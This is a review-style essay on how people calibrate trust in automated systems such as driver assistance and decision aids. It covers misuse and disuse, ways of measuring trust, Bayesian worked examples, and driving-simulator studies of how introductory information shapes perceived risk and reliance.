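# Trust calibration with automated systems: how information given at the start shapes perceived risk and reliance

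## What calibrated trust is and how it differs from blind trust

Trust calibration is the match between how much a person trusts an automated system and what that system can do. Autopilots, driver-assistance systems, diagnostic aids and chatbots all take over part of a job that a person would otherwise do alone, and all sometimes fail. Someone who trusts such a system too much may miss its errors, and someone who trusts it too little misses out on useful help. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) traces the subject to work on computerised decision aids and control rooms in the 1980s. Users of the early aids tended to follow advice even when it was clearly wrong, while some operators ignored control systems they should have heeded, and accidents followed.

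People form a view of a system before they use it, drawing on manuals, training, brands, warnings or demonstrations. These sources provide introductory information, and the trust people hold before any direct experience is initial trust. Introductory information may change how risky reliance feels, how much trust people report and what they then do. Separate evidence is needed to show that it also makes their reliance more accurate, because trust can rise or fall without people getting better at knowing when the system will fail.

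### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Most researchers use the definition of trust from Lee and See's *Trust in Automation* (2004), a review that drew on psychology, sociology and organisational research. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person could come to harm. Trust is relevant only if the person's goals depend at least partly on the system.

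Reliance is what the person does, such as using the system, following its advice or watching it less closely. Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance using a sequence from the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein. Beliefs about a system shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent this. An operator may trust an automatic controller and still leave it off because there is no time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and self-confidence also affect behaviour independently of trust. A 1994 experiment described by Mehrotra and colleagues shows how much trust and reliance can differ. Bauhs and Cooke gave people information about an expert system, which helped bring their confidence into line with the system's reliability but had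 little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

Trustworthiness, unlike trust, is a property of the system. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, distinguish actual trustworthiness from perceived trustworthiness, the user's assessment of it. A brochure can raise perceived trustworthiness without changing the system.

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley gave the two ways reliance can go wrong their standard names, misuse and disuse. Misuse is relying on automation too much, which can lead to poor monitoring or biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting or underusing it. They describe false alarms as a common cause of disuse, often because designers set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the dangerous condition is. Suppose a fault is present in one check out of 1,000, and an alarm catches every fault but also goes off in 1% of healthy checks.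 It will sound about eleven times per 1,000 checks, and about ten of those alarms will be false. Operators who learn to ignore the alarm are responding to that experience. Parasuraman and Riley also used "abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate a task without due regard for the people who must work with the result.

Lee and See give cases of both errors. When a navigation system on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and so reduced their benefits.

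### Calibration, resolution and a worked example

Misuse and disuse depend partly on how well trust fits capability. Lee and See show this on a graph with the system's capability along the bottom and the person's trust up the side. Calibrated trust lies on the diagonal, where trust matches capability. Overtrust lies above the line and may lead to misuse, while distrust lies below it and may lead to disuse.

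Resolution is how finely a person's trust separates different levels of capability. It is low when a person trusts a system about equally for the things it does very well and the things it does poorly. Specificity is a related idea. Trust has high functional specificity when it attaches to particular functions or modes, such as lane keeping rather than the whole car, and high temporal specificity when it follows changes in capability from moment to moment.

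An invented example shows how much resolution helps. A person has 100 cases to decide with the help of an aid. The aid is right on 95% of the 80 easy cases and 40% of the 20 hard ones. Working alone, the person is right on 70% of each kind.

| What the person does | Correct, 80 easy cases | Correct, 20 hard cases | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always relies on the aid | 76 | 8 | 84 |
| Never relies on the aid | 56 | 14 | 70 |
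| Relies on easy cases only | 76 | 14 | 90 |
| Relies on 80 cases picked at random | 72 | 9.2 | 81.2 (on average) |

A user who correctly believes that the aid is 84% accurate on average, and therefore always relies on it, gets 84 correct answers. That is six fewer than the 90 available to somebody who relies on it only for easy cases. The user's belief is 11 points too low for each of the 80 easy cases and 44 points too high for each of the 20 hard ones, and these errors cancel out (80 × 11 = 20 × 44). Judged by its average, this user's trust is perfectly calibrated, but it has no resolution because it is the same for easy and hard cases.

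In the example, people do best by relying on the aid whenever it is more likely to be right than they are, so the right amount of reliance depends on the person as well as the machine. A specialist who gets 97% of both kinds of case right should never defer to this aid, even if the specialist's trust in it is accurate. The calculation also assumes that users can tell easy cases from hard ones and that all mistakes are equally serious. Neither assumption is safe in driving, where missing a hazard does far more harm than braking unnecessarily.

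### Blind trust

Blind trust is reliance that does not change with evidence about when the system is likely to fail. The idea is nearly as old as the field. Mehrotra and colleagues quote Knee and Schryver, who studied operators of intelligent machines and used "blind reliance" to mean accepting the machine's actions without question. Knee and Schryver thought that consistently reliable performance could itself cause blind reliance when operators did not fully understand the machine's task.

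High trust differs from blind trust. If the aid's accuracy on hard cases rises from 40% to 75%, always relying on it becomes the best policy, with 91 correct answers against 90 for relying on it only in easy cases. A person who always relies on the improved aid may have checked its record, or may never have considered it. Their behaviour looks the same until the aid gets worse at something, when the careful user adjusts their reliance and the other does not. To detect blind trust, an experimenter therefore has to vary the system's reliability, or the evidence about it, and see whether reliance changes accordingly.

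Some evidence suggests that people inclined to trust automation are no more likely to trust it blindly. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, who used a questionnaire to measure people's general tendency to trust automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on this "complacency" scale detected 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers detected 18.7%. Lee and See suggest, as a possibility for further research, that people who trust readily may also be better at adjusting their trust, but one surprising result doesn't establish this.

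### Layers of trust and kinds of risk

Some of the trust a person brings to a new system has little to do with that system. *Trust in automated vehicles* (Walker, Forster and colleagues, 2023) describes a three-layer model by Hoff and Bashir that many driving researchers use. Dispositional trust is a person's general readiness to trust automation, a stable trait that varies with age, culture and personality. Situational trust is the trust a person shows at a particular moment, such as when overtaking on a certain road in certain weather. Learned trust comes from what the person knows about the particular system, starting with what they have read and heard and changing as they use it.

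Walker and colleagues, several of whom have worked with versions of the model, find the border between situational and learned trust too vague. Researchers interpret the terms differently or use them interchangeably, which makes findings hard to compare. Walker and colleagues would prefer to separate the expectations people hold before using a system from calibration through experience, though they accept that some calibration happens before first use. Their complaint seems fair, but loose terminology is no reason to drop the idea of situational trust. In a 2020 Georgia Tech dissertation, *Development and validation of the situational trust scale for automated driving (STS-AD)*, participants drove one route with lane keeping alone and another with both lane keeping and adaptive cruise control. The results supported situational trust as a distinct construct.

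Perceived risk also comes in two forms. Perceived situational risk is how dangerous the circumstances seem, whichever system is in use. Perceived relational risk is how risky it seems to depend on a particular system. Fog on a motorway raises perceived situational risk in any car. A news report about faulty sensors in one model raises the perceived relational risk of that model, even on a clear day. In a 2022 review with Bruce Walker, Stuck and Tomlinson argue that people need trust only where risk exists or seems to exist. The little research they found showed that perceived situational risk affected whether people relied on automation, and that higher perceived relational risk was strongly associated with lower trust.

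The two can be studied separately. *No Risk No Trust* (2019) used nine driving scenarios to study what makes an automated drive seem risky, and participants judged the risk by the type of traffic and by whether vehicles behaved abnormally. The separation matters for research on introductory information because a leaflet about a car cannot change driving conditions such as fog. A study that measures only how dangerous the drive felt may therefore miss what the leaflet changed.

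### What reliance means at each level of driving automation

Much of the evidence on early information comes from driving, where the right amount of reliance depends on the kind of automation. The engineering body SAE sorts driving automation into six levels, and Walker and colleagues describe the human's role in each. At Levels 0 to 2, the human is always driving and is fully responsible. The car may brake in an emergency (Level 0), keep its distance or its lane (Level 1), or do both at once (Level 2), but the driver has to supervise it constantly.

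Level 3, or conditional automation, lets the driver look away from the road. The usual example is a traffic-jam system that handles slow motorway driving. When it reaches its limits, at roadworks or an exit, it issues a take-over request, and the driver has to resume control within a reasonable time. Levels 4 and 5 do not depend on a human to take over. A Level 4 taxi works only in certain places or conditions, whereas a Level 5 vehicle could go wherever a trained driver could.

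Whether an act counts as misuse therefore depends on the car's level of automation. Reading a message while Level 2 assistance is running is overreliance, but at Level 3 it is an intended use of the system, provided that the driver can still respond to a take-over request. Walker and colleagues expect overtrust to be the main safety problem at the lower levels and underuse to be the main problem at the higher ones, though a less serious one. Their forecast depends on Level 4 and 5 vehicles being able to manage without a human in the conditions they are designed for.

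### How researchers measure trust and reliance

Because trust is an attitude, researchers mostly measure it with questionnaires. By one estimate that Scharowski and colleagues cite, 89% of publications measuring trust in AI use them. The most popular is a twelve-item scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000, with seven items expressing trust and five expressing distrust. They regarded trust and distrust as opposite ends of a single dimension, and many researchers reverse the scores on the distrust items and average all twelve. Scharowski and colleagues tested that practice with 1,485 people, who watched interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI and rated them. A single dimension fitted the ratings poorly, but separate dimensions for trust and distrust fitted acceptably.

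If trust and distrust are separate dimensions, a warning could make people more suspicious of a system without making them less confident in it, and a single average score would hide the difference. Walker and colleagues are inclined to disagree. They point out that negatively worded items often cluster together because people respond differently to negative wording, so the second dimension may be an artefact of the questionnaire. The dispute is unresolved, and reporting both scores is an easy precaution.

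Other scales include perceived risk in their measure of trust. The Human-Computer Trust Scale averages nine items covering competence, benevolence, perceived risk and the legal or physical safeguards around a technology. A message that only made a system seem less risky would therefore change its trust score without changing how competent people thought it was.

Single ratings ("how much do you trust the system now?") are quicker, and researchers can repeat them during a drive to track changes in trust. But they are crude, and few have been properly validated. Walker and colleagues advise using them only when there is no alternative.

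Behaviour gives evidence of reliance. In driving studies, researchers record how often drivers look at the road, and whether and when they take back control. With decision aids, they count how often people accept advice or change an initial answer after seeing a recommendation. Self-reported trust and behaviour sometimes agree well. Walker and colleagues cite work by Hergeth and others, who found a strong relationship between drivers' trust ratings and how often they monitored the automation. But the two measures aren't interchangeable, because a driver may watch the road closely out of habit or look away out of boredom.

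None of these measures shows calibration by itself, since calibration is a relation between trust and the system's performance. In *How Much Trust is Enough?*, Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) try to establish which scores on the Human-Computer Trust Scale mean too little or too much trust. In two studies, with 711 and 227 participants, people watched a short video about police facial recognition or biometric payment, completed the scale and then chose a phrase for their trust, from "I completely do not trust it" to "I trust it completely". The researchers set their cut-offs by matching scores to phrases, and they treat complete trust as a sign of possible overtrust. That is a reasonable prompt to look more closely, but they didn't use the systems' accuracy to set the cut-offs, so a high score could come from a gullible user of a bad system or a well-informed user of a good one. They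 also say that the scores need interpreting in context.

The same problem affects any experiment that reports only a change in average trust or total reliance. In the earlier example, a warning might lead the person who relies on the aid in all 100 cases to rely on it in only 80. If the person stops relying on it in the 20 hard cases, correct answers rise from 84 to 90. If the 20 cases are random, correct answers fall to about 81. Total reliance is the same either way, so it doesn't show whether the warning helped or did harm.

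The two outcomes differ in how often the person follows good advice compared with bad. The aid gives 84 right answers and 16 wrong ones. The person who drops the hard cases follows 76 of the right answers (about 90%) and four of the wrong ones (25%). A person who drops cases at random follows about 80% of each. A study can make this comparison only if its designers know when the system was right and record what people did each time.

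### An objection from 2026, and some answers

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object to how researchers use the idea of calibration, partly because of how they measure it. They argue that calibrated trust and appropriate reliance are distinct concepts, but that researchers measure both in largely the same way, for instance by counting how often users agree with a system and follow its predictions. The confusion dates back to at least one early study, which Mehrotra and colleagues say defined trust calibration as the relation between *reliance* and reliability. They also found that there is still no agreed definition of appropriate trust. Even Kraus et al. (2019), who carefully define calibrated trust in *The more you know* as an exact match with the system's capabilities, add that the absence of misuse and disuse reflects it. But a person may avoid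 both for other reasons, such as a supervisor's orders.

Benk and Sokol's larger argument is about which kinds of decision calibration applies to. They imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail with a storm coming. An app recommends the left-hand path because it is shorter, which is correct. The hiker takes it, finds no shelter, slips on wet ground and injures their head. The app was right and the hiker's trust in it was justified, but nobody had asked whether the shortest path was the right goal, or whether the hiker should turn back.

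Benk and Sokol call this a large-world problem, where the goals, options and possible consequences are partly unknown or unknowable. They say calibration belongs to small-world problems, where someone can list the possibilities and identify the correct answers. Calibration also needs a stable standard of correctness, which an AI system can shift by changing what its user wants. Deciding whether to trust the system is then only one of the user's options, along with waiting, gathering information or following a rule.

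Defenders of calibration can reply that the concept needs a stricter definition, and Benk and Sokol discuss two such proposals. Guo and colleagues (2024) measure reliance using statistical decision theory. They specify the value of each outcome, calculate how well an ideally rational user would do with the available information, and compare real users with that benchmark. The 90 correct answers in the 100-case example are a simple benchmark of this kind. Hullman and colleagues (2025) find that experiments often don't fully specify the decision problem, and suggest that studies without such a framework can describe what people do but cannot rigorously judge whether they did well. Benk and Sokol answer that both proposals assume someone has already defined the decision problem, which excludes the cases that interest them most.

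The measurement complaint is sound, and researchers can address it by asking people about their trust, recording their reliance, and comparing that reliance with the system's actual errors. The argument about large worlds limits the scope of calibration without refuting it, and Benk and Sokol themselves accept that calibration is useful for well-defined problems. Researchers can establish whether a driver resumed control in time, or whether someone in an experiment accepted a diagnosis known to be wrong. The argument is much stronger when a person asks a chatbot whether to change careers, because no experimenter knows the right answer.

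## Theories of how early information changes trust and perceived risk

A theory of how introductory information affects trust and perceived risk must explain how people form expectations of a system from words, pictures and reputations, and what happens to those expectations once the system starts to succeed and fail.

### The feedback loop

In the most influential account, Lee and See describe trust and reliance as a loop. Information about the automation, some of it from reputation and gossip, shapes people's beliefs about the system. Those beliefs affect their trust, which affects whether they intend to rely on the system and then whether they do. Relying on it shows them how it performs, and this new information shapes their beliefs again.

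In this account, early information can determine whether the loop starts. People seldom use a system they distrust, so they see little of what it can do and their trust has little chance to grow. People who trust a system highly may watch it less, and their trust may keep growing despite occasional faults. Two operators who start with almost the same level of trust can therefore end up with very different levels. One switches the automation on, sees it work and comes to trust it more, while the other stays with manual control and may come to trust it less. Lee and See suggest that this process may explain the large differences researchers have found between individuals.

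How easily distrust persists depends on what the automation does. An operator can ignore a system that highlights possible targets and still see whether it highlights the right ones. But the operator has to let an automatic pump controller run the pump to find out how well it works. Lee and See think this may be one reason operators' trust does not fully recover when unreliable automation improves.

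They also sort information by what it is about: the system's performance (what it has done), its process (how it works) or its purpose (what its designers meant it to do). A new user has little information about performance but may have a clear statement of purpose. In a 1996 experiment by Muir and Moray, operators who read a description of the automation's purpose began with high trust based on that purpose. Such trust may turn out to be justified, but a buyer who learns that a system is for motorway driving knows only where to use it, not how often it fails there.

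Trust also takes time to adjust. When Lee and Moray modelled how operators' trust changed over time, they found that a fault had its largest effect immediately and a smaller effect that faded gradually. Their equation accounted for 60% to 86% of the variation in how much operators relied on the automation. If trust carries over from one moment to the next, a first impression can still affect reliance after the user has begun to see evidence against it.

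### From expectation to experience

Kraus and colleagues combined this loop with Hoff and Bashir's layers of trust to model a person's first encounter with an automated vehicle. Before the drive, marketing and other information create general expectations about how the car will work, which lead to initial learned trust. During the drive, the person compares those expectations with what the car does and what its display shows, and revises them. This produces dynamic learned trust, and the person judges the next event against the revised expectations. Personality, prior knowledge and current beliefs influence every stage, so two drivers may draw different conclusions from the same event.

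Kraus and colleagues expect trust to change most easily at the beginning, when a person's assessment of a new technology is still vague, and to settle with use. Their model implies that trust rises while an automated car drives without trouble and dips after a take-over request or a malfunction. A take-over request occurs when the car reaches a limit its designers knew about, whereas a malfunction is a sudden error in conditions the car should manage. Either can disappoint a driver who expected flawless automation.

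A malfunction without serious consequences may also increase the driver's trust in the long run. The driver learns what happens when the car fails, which reduces uncertainty and perhaps anxiety.

Kraus and colleagues considered two ways that telling people about malfunctions in advance might affect trust. It might reduce initial trust and even discourage people from using the system, or it might protect trust later, because a failure that the driver already knows about would not contradict their expectations. They predicted that it would protect trust and tested this in a driving simulator.

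The model is useful for organising evidence, but it can explain a fall in a driver's trust after a malfunction as disappointment and a rise as learning. To be testable, it needs a rule for how far a given event should change a given expectation. Kraus and colleagues noted that the two theories they built on still needed empirical validation.

### Where perceived risk enters

In Lee and See's loop, perceived risk comes in after trust, when a person decides whether to rely on the system. The more detailed model by Stuck, Tomlinson and Bruce Walker includes perceived situational risk, perceived relational risk and risk-taking propensity, a person's general readiness to take chances. Two people who read the same leaflet and believe it equally may therefore act differently.

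*Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner, Robinette and Howard, 2018) uses the trust fall, a game in which one person leans backwards and another catches them, to explain what makes a decision to trust risky. Leaning back seems riskier if the catcher looks weak or unwilling, which is relational risk in Stuck and Tomlinson's terms. It also seems riskier over broken glass than over soft grass, which is situational risk, and riskier to someone with a bad back. Wagner and colleagues calculate risk by multiplying the loss from a bad outcome by its probability, then compare the result with how averse to risk the person is. Learning that the catcher is a weightlifter changes the probability of a fall but not how much a fall onto glass would hurt.

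Theorists disagree about whether higher perceived risk should make people rely on a system less or more. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) predict less in their model of trust between people, arguing that people act only if their trust exceeds the risk they perceive. Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024), in *Trust Us*, adapt this comparison to AI, but they define perceived risk as everything a person might gain or lose by managing without the system. If an accident blocks the motorway and the navigation system recommends the next exit, staying on the motorway becomes the risky choice, so a driver who recognises this has more reason to follow the advice.

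Both predictions can be right, depending on whether the danger comes from using the system or from doing without it. Fog may make both automated and manual driving dangerous, so a driver's rating of the fog's risk does not show which they would prefer. Researchers who want to predict reliance need to ask how risky each option seems.

Wisniewski and colleagues also show how a person can judge a system accurately and still rely on it wrongly. A driver may know exactly how good an outdated navigation system is but underestimate their own ability to find the way, and so follow advice they should ignore. A leaflet that correctly states the system's accuracy cannot prevent this mistake.

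Risk might also change trust itself. *The effects of risk on initial trust formation* (Johansen, Selart and Grønhaug, 2013) describes competing views on trust between people. Das and Teng treat perceived risk and trust as opposites, so that one falls as the other rises, whereas Mayer, Davis and Schoorman hold that risk affects the decision to act but not trust itself. Johansen and colleagues predict that risk lowers initial trust because it makes people more alert to threats, more inclined to see them in ambiguous situations, and more attentive to information that doesn't fit. If the same holds for machines, a frightening message about icy roads could reduce trust in a car that the message never mentions. That is a big assumption, since Lee and See warn against carelessly applying findings about trust between people to automation, partly because automation has no intentions of its own.

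*Real-time Trust Prediction in Conditionally Automated Driving Using Physiological Measures* (2022) cites a study in which people who perceived more risk had lower initial learned trust in automated vehicles, and people who thought the vehicles useful had higher trust. The link between risk and trust is a correlation, so it doesn't show whether perceived risk reduced trust or distrust made the vehicles seem risky.

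In *Modelling perceived risk and trust in driving automation*, drivers encountered merging and hard-braking vehicles on a motorway and rated both perceived risk and trust after each event. The two ratings were highly correlated, and both depended mostly on how the neighbouring vehicles moved relative to the car. This makes risk and trust hard to separate, but they could still be distinct, because a car that brakes late in traffic both makes the situation more dangerous and gives the driver a reason to doubt the car. Realistic danger is also hard to create in experiments. *How Can I Trust You* notes that many simulated studies use money to give participants something at stake.

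### Anchors, disappointments, warnings and brands

Researchers have proposed several mechanisms by which early information could change trust, and they differ most over what happens when the system fails.

Anchoring is the tendency to start from an initial figure or impression and adjust it too little. If one person hears that a system is 95% accurate and another hears 70%, the first should still trust it more after both watch the same performance, even if it includes failures. Lee and See cite evidence from Fox and Boehm-Davis that people who began with unreliable automation trusted it less and relied on it less even after it improved. Those people learned from experience, and a sentence in a manual may not have as lasting an effect. A lasting difference in trust is also not necessarily a mistake. If the 95% figure comes from thorough testing, users have good reason to be slow to abandon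 it. Anchoring is a bias only when people give the first information more weight than its source deserves, which an experimenter could check by varying the source.

A rival idea is that high expectations make failures more damaging to trust. Some researchers think people approach automation with a "perfect automation schema", a belief that machines work almost flawlessly, which Langer (2022) describes as an expectation of high and consistent performance. A single error would contradict this belief and sharply reduce trust. Lee and See cite work by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people who expected perfect automation could stop using it once they found it was imperfect. Taken to its limit, the theory predicts, unlike anchoring, that the people who heard the most praise will trust the system most before it fails and least afterward. Researchers disagree about how common the schema is. *The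 (Im)perfect Automation Schema* (Rieger, Kugler and colleagues, 2024) notes that recent research contradicts the earlier evidence for it.

If automation failures reduce trust because they surprise people, warning users beforehand should limit the loss. Consistent with this, Lee and See report that people will rely on faulty automation if they know about the fault in advance, and that a small fault with unpredictable effects harms trust more than a large but constant one. Forewarned users should therefore start with no more trust than other users, and lose less of it when the automation fails.

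A smaller loss of trust is not always an improvement, though. A driver who has been warned that a car's sensors work badly in heavy rain should lose less trust after a failure in heavy rain, having already allowed for it, but not after a failure on a dry day. If the warning also reduces the loss of trust after the dry-day failure, the driver has learned to excuse failures in general, which is closer to blind trust than to calibration. Experimenters can distinguish calibration from this general leniency only if they include failures that the warning did not cover.

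Some early information changes how much people trust a system without helping them judge its ability. Lee and See describe an online survey of more than 1,400 people in which the credibility of websites depended heavily on features such as fast responses, a physical address and photographs of the organisation. A formal photograph of the author made a research article seem more trustworthy, and an informal one made it seem less so. In another study, pilots were more inclined to follow a system's advice blindly when it came with detailed pictures. A well-known brand may work in the same way, and researchers have tested brand names on users of decision aids. If people have only such cues, their trust should rise about as much for a bad system as for a good one, and as much for hard cases as for easy ones, so resolution would not improve.

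Vivid information can also lower trust in a system, whether or not it is reliable. Lee and See point out that people judge risks differently when they hear about specific cases instead of percentages. According to *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception* (2025), people often focus on worst cases such as fatal crashes, however rare, and may distrust a reliable system. A film of one crash and a table of crash rates could both be accurate but lead to very different levels of trust.

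### A Bayesian illustration

Bayes' rule provides a standard for judging whether people revise their expectations too little or too much. The following invented example shows how an ideal learner would behave. Real users may behave differently.

Two people are about to use a system that is right 80% of the time, though neither knows this. The trusting user has read an enthusiastic review, and the cautious user has read a critical one. A Beta distribution can represent each person's belief about the system's accuracy with two numbers, which act like counts of successes and failures already seen. The trusting user starts at Beta(18,2) and so expects the system to be right 18 times in 20, or 90% of the time. The cautious user starts at Beta(7,3) and expects 70%. Each new success adds one to the first number, and each new failure adds one to the second.

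| | Trusting user, Beta(18,2) | Cautious user, Beta(7,3) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reliability before use | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| After 8 successes in 10 uses | 26/30 = 0.87 | 15/20 = 0.75 |
| After 80 successes in 100 uses | 98/120 = 0.82 | 87/110 = 0.79 |

After reading the reviews, the two users' estimates of reliability were 20 percentage points apart. After 100 uses, the gap is under three points and both estimates are close to the truth. The ratio of the two numbers in a belief determines the reliability a person expects, and their sum determines how firmly the person holds that belief. Someone who began with Beta(180,20) would also expect 90% reliability, but would still expect 87% after the same 100 uses. Early information can therefore have a lasting effect even when a person learns perfectly rationally, provided they had good reason to be so confident at the start.

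All this assumes that both people use the system. Suppose each use gains 1, perhaps in time saved, and each failure loses 4. If the system is right with probability p, the expected result of relying on it is 1 − 4(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 0.75. The trusting user expects to gain 0.6 per use and relies on the system. The cautious user expects to lose 0.2 per use and declines, although the system's true reliability of 0.80 would bring an average gain of 0.2. Without other evidence, the cautious user never corrects the mistaken estimate they formed from the critical review. Ten uses would have raised that estimate to 0.75, the point at which they become indifferent between relying on the system and declining.

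The opposite mistake, trusting too much at first, tends to correct itself, but slowly. If the system were right only 70% of the time, the trusting user would start using it anyway and, with typical results, would need about 60 uses before expected reliability fell to 0.75, losing about 12 units in all. The correction also depends on noticing failures. If the user missed half of them, the system would appear to be right 85% of the time, and the user would keep relying on it indefinitely. The less careful monitoring that Lee and See describe can sustain excessive trust in this way.

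*A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* defines the risk of using automation as the number of tasks that fail under automation divided by the number of tasks done under automation. Researchers can compare this with the failure rate under manual control. They can't make this comparison for someone who never switches the system on, because the risk would be zero divided by zero.

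The cautious user keeps avoiding the system partly because the example covers only the next use. This user would expect to lose about two units over ten trial uses, which is little if hundreds of uses lie ahead and the system might prove better than expected. Lee and See mention that people do explore in this way, knowingly accepting worse performance to learn how a system behaves. People could get the same evidence with less loss from a demonstration, a friend's experience, or a system that lets them see its advice without following it.

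In the example, perceived situational risk is represented by the loss from a failure. If fog raises that loss from 4 to 20 and changes nothing else, relying on the system is worthwhile only if its reliability exceeds 0.95. Both users now decline to rely on it, although neither has changed their opinion of it. An experimenter who recorded only their behaviour might conclude that the fog had made them lose trust in the system.

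If two people hold their beliefs equally firmly and see the same results, Bayes' rule adds the same counts of successes and failures to both beliefs, so the person who started with the higher expectation always keeps the higher one. If the more trusting person became the more doubtful one after a single failure, that would point either to violated expectations or to an initial belief that was high but weakly held.

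### How trust changes from one use to the next

Real people's trust doesn't necessarily follow Bayes' rule. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) measured how trust changed each time people used a decision aid. They showed 75 adults 150 pictures for two seconds each. After a distracting task, the participants completed 40 trials. In each trial, they chose which of two pictures they had seen, received a recommendation from an automated aid, made a final choice and found out whether that choice was right. Then they rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. Participants knew that it was imperfect but not how reliable it was.

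The average change in trust depended on what had just happened:

| First answer | Aid's advice | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

The two remaining combinations were too rare to analyse.

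Failures changed trust more than successes. When participants' first and final answers were both wrong, trust fell 4.2 points after bad advice and rose 1.6 after good advice. When both answers were right, it fell 3.7 points and rose 1.2. Both differences were statistically clear, with effect sizes of 0.66 and 0.62 standard deviations. Earlier experiments had found the same asymmetry with only one or two failures, and Yang and colleagues showed that it persists when as many as 12 of the 40 recommendations are wrong.

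The Beta example shows that a rational person can also respond more strongly to failure than to success. Anyone who expects a system to be right most of the time learns more from a failure than from a success. For a person who expects reliability of p, Bayes' rule makes the drop in expected reliability after a failure p/(1 − p) times as large as the rise after a success, which is nine times at an expected reliability of 0.90 and three times at 0.75. In the experiment, drops in trust were about 2.6 and 3.1 times as large as rises. Trust ratings are not probabilities, so the comparison is rough, but the asymmetry alone does not prove that people overreact to failure.

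Other results fit the simple Beta model less well. When participants had first chosen correctly and the aid then gave bad advice, their trust fell by 5.0 points if they ended up with the wrong answer and by 3.7 if they kept the right one. The aid had made the same error in both cases, so a learner who only counted its successes and failures would have lowered their trust equally. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how things turned out. However, participants decided for themselves whether to follow the advice, so the two groups of trials may have differed in other ways. When the advice was good, the trust gains for the two outcomes (1.9 and 1.6 points) did not differ reliably.

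Participants also gave the aid more credit for being right when they had first been wrong (1.9 points against 1.2). They seemed to penalise it more for being wrong when they had first been right, but that difference was only marginally significant. Yang and colleagues call this a contrast effect and consider it an irrational way of adjusting trust. That seems too harsh, because a picture that fooled the participant was probably hard, and success on a hard case is better evidence of ability than success on an easy one. A Bayesian learner who took difficulty into account would show a similar pattern.

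The simple model also predicts different reactions at the three levels of reliability. People who learn that an aid is right 90% of the time should barely react to another success, while people with a 70% aid should react more. Once their expectations match the true rates, Bayes' rule makes the second reaction three times as large after the same amount of experience. Yang and colleagues found no significant effect of reliability on the size of the changes. This is weak evidence against the model, though 40 trials may have been too few for expectations to settle, and the researchers chose their sample size expecting large effects.

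These small changes added up over the session. Trust after the last trial averaged 56.6 with the 70% aid, 73.8 with the 80% aid and 81.6 with the 90% aid, so participants could broadly tell a better aid from a worse one without knowing the figures. Before the experiment, they had also completed a questionnaire on their general tendency to trust automation. Among people with equally reliable aids, those who scored ten points higher on it still finished with about 4.5 points more trust in the aid. However, a general tendency differs from a belief formed from a leaflet, and every participant received the same introduction, so the experiment cannot show how long the effect of a different introduction would have lasted.

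## Driving-simulator experiments on what people are told before a first drive

To find out how introductory information affects people, researchers need to give them different introductions and then put them all in the same situation. Driving simulators let researchers place the same obstacle on the same stretch of motorway for every driver, without injuring those who react too late. That safety is also the method's main weakness, because trust is relevant only when people could come to harm.

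### Stated reliability and dangerous roads

The central study of perceived risk is *No Risk No Trust* by Li, Holthausen, Stuck and Walker (2019). They thought researchers had underestimated how much perceived risk affects drivers' trust, especially during a first encounter with a system, and ran two experiments to study this.

In the first experiment, which used nine driving scenarios, participants judged risk by the type of traffic and by vehicles' abnormal behaviour. Such cues can indicate both situational risk (from the circumstances) and relational risk (from depending on this particular car). A cyclist riding close by or another vehicle swerving makes the road more dangerous for any car. If the automated car itself swerves, the driver also has a reason to doubt that car.

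In the second experiment, Li and colleagues varied both what they told drivers about the automation's reliability and how risky the driving situation was. Participants reported the most trust and the least relational risk, and judged the automation most reliable, when the situation was low in risk and they had been told the system was highly reliable. The abstract doesn't give the number of participants or the size of any effect, so the practical importance of the result is unclear. It is also unclear from the abstract whether reassuring information had as much effect in a high-risk situation as in a low-risk one.

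In principle, a description of reliability should matter most where a failure would do the most harm. Suppose, using invented figures, that drivers read in a leaflet that one car fails 10 times in 10,000 kilometres and another fails 100 times. Suppose also that one failure in 50 causes a collision in light traffic, and one in five does in dense traffic.

| Expected collisions per 10,000 km | Light traffic | Dense traffic |
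|---|---|---|
| Car that fails 10 times | 0.2 | 2 |
| Car that fails 100 times | 2 | 20 |

Choosing the better car prevents 1.8 collisions in light traffic and 18 in dense traffic. A driver who believes the leaflet should therefore see a much bigger difference in relational risk between the two cars in dense traffic. The driver's opinion of each car's ability should not change with the traffic, because each car fails as often in light traffic as in dense traffic.

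The participants in the 2019 experiment did not keep the two judgements separate. Their trust in the car and their estimate of its reliability were highest in the low-risk situation, although a safer road is no evidence of how well the car was built. The danger of the road may have biased their opinion of the car, or they may have been judging sensibly. A stated reliability is an average, and a driver can reasonably expect a car to fail more often among cyclists and merging lorries than on an empty road. Trust that falls in difficult traffic would then show good resolution. To decide between these explanations, researchers would have to compare people's estimates with the car's actual failures in each kind of traffic.

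The same comparison would show whether the introduction helped. Participants clearly took the information into account, but believing it improves calibration only if it is true. If both descriptions were given for the same automation, at least one was wrong, and the participants who believed it formed a less accurate view of the automation as a result.

### Whether relational risk is just low trust

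In the 2019 experiment, trust, perceived reliability and perceived relational risk (how risky drivers thought it was to depend on the car) all changed together. The three questionnaires may have measured a single attitude, or they may have measured different things that all depend on how often the car fails.

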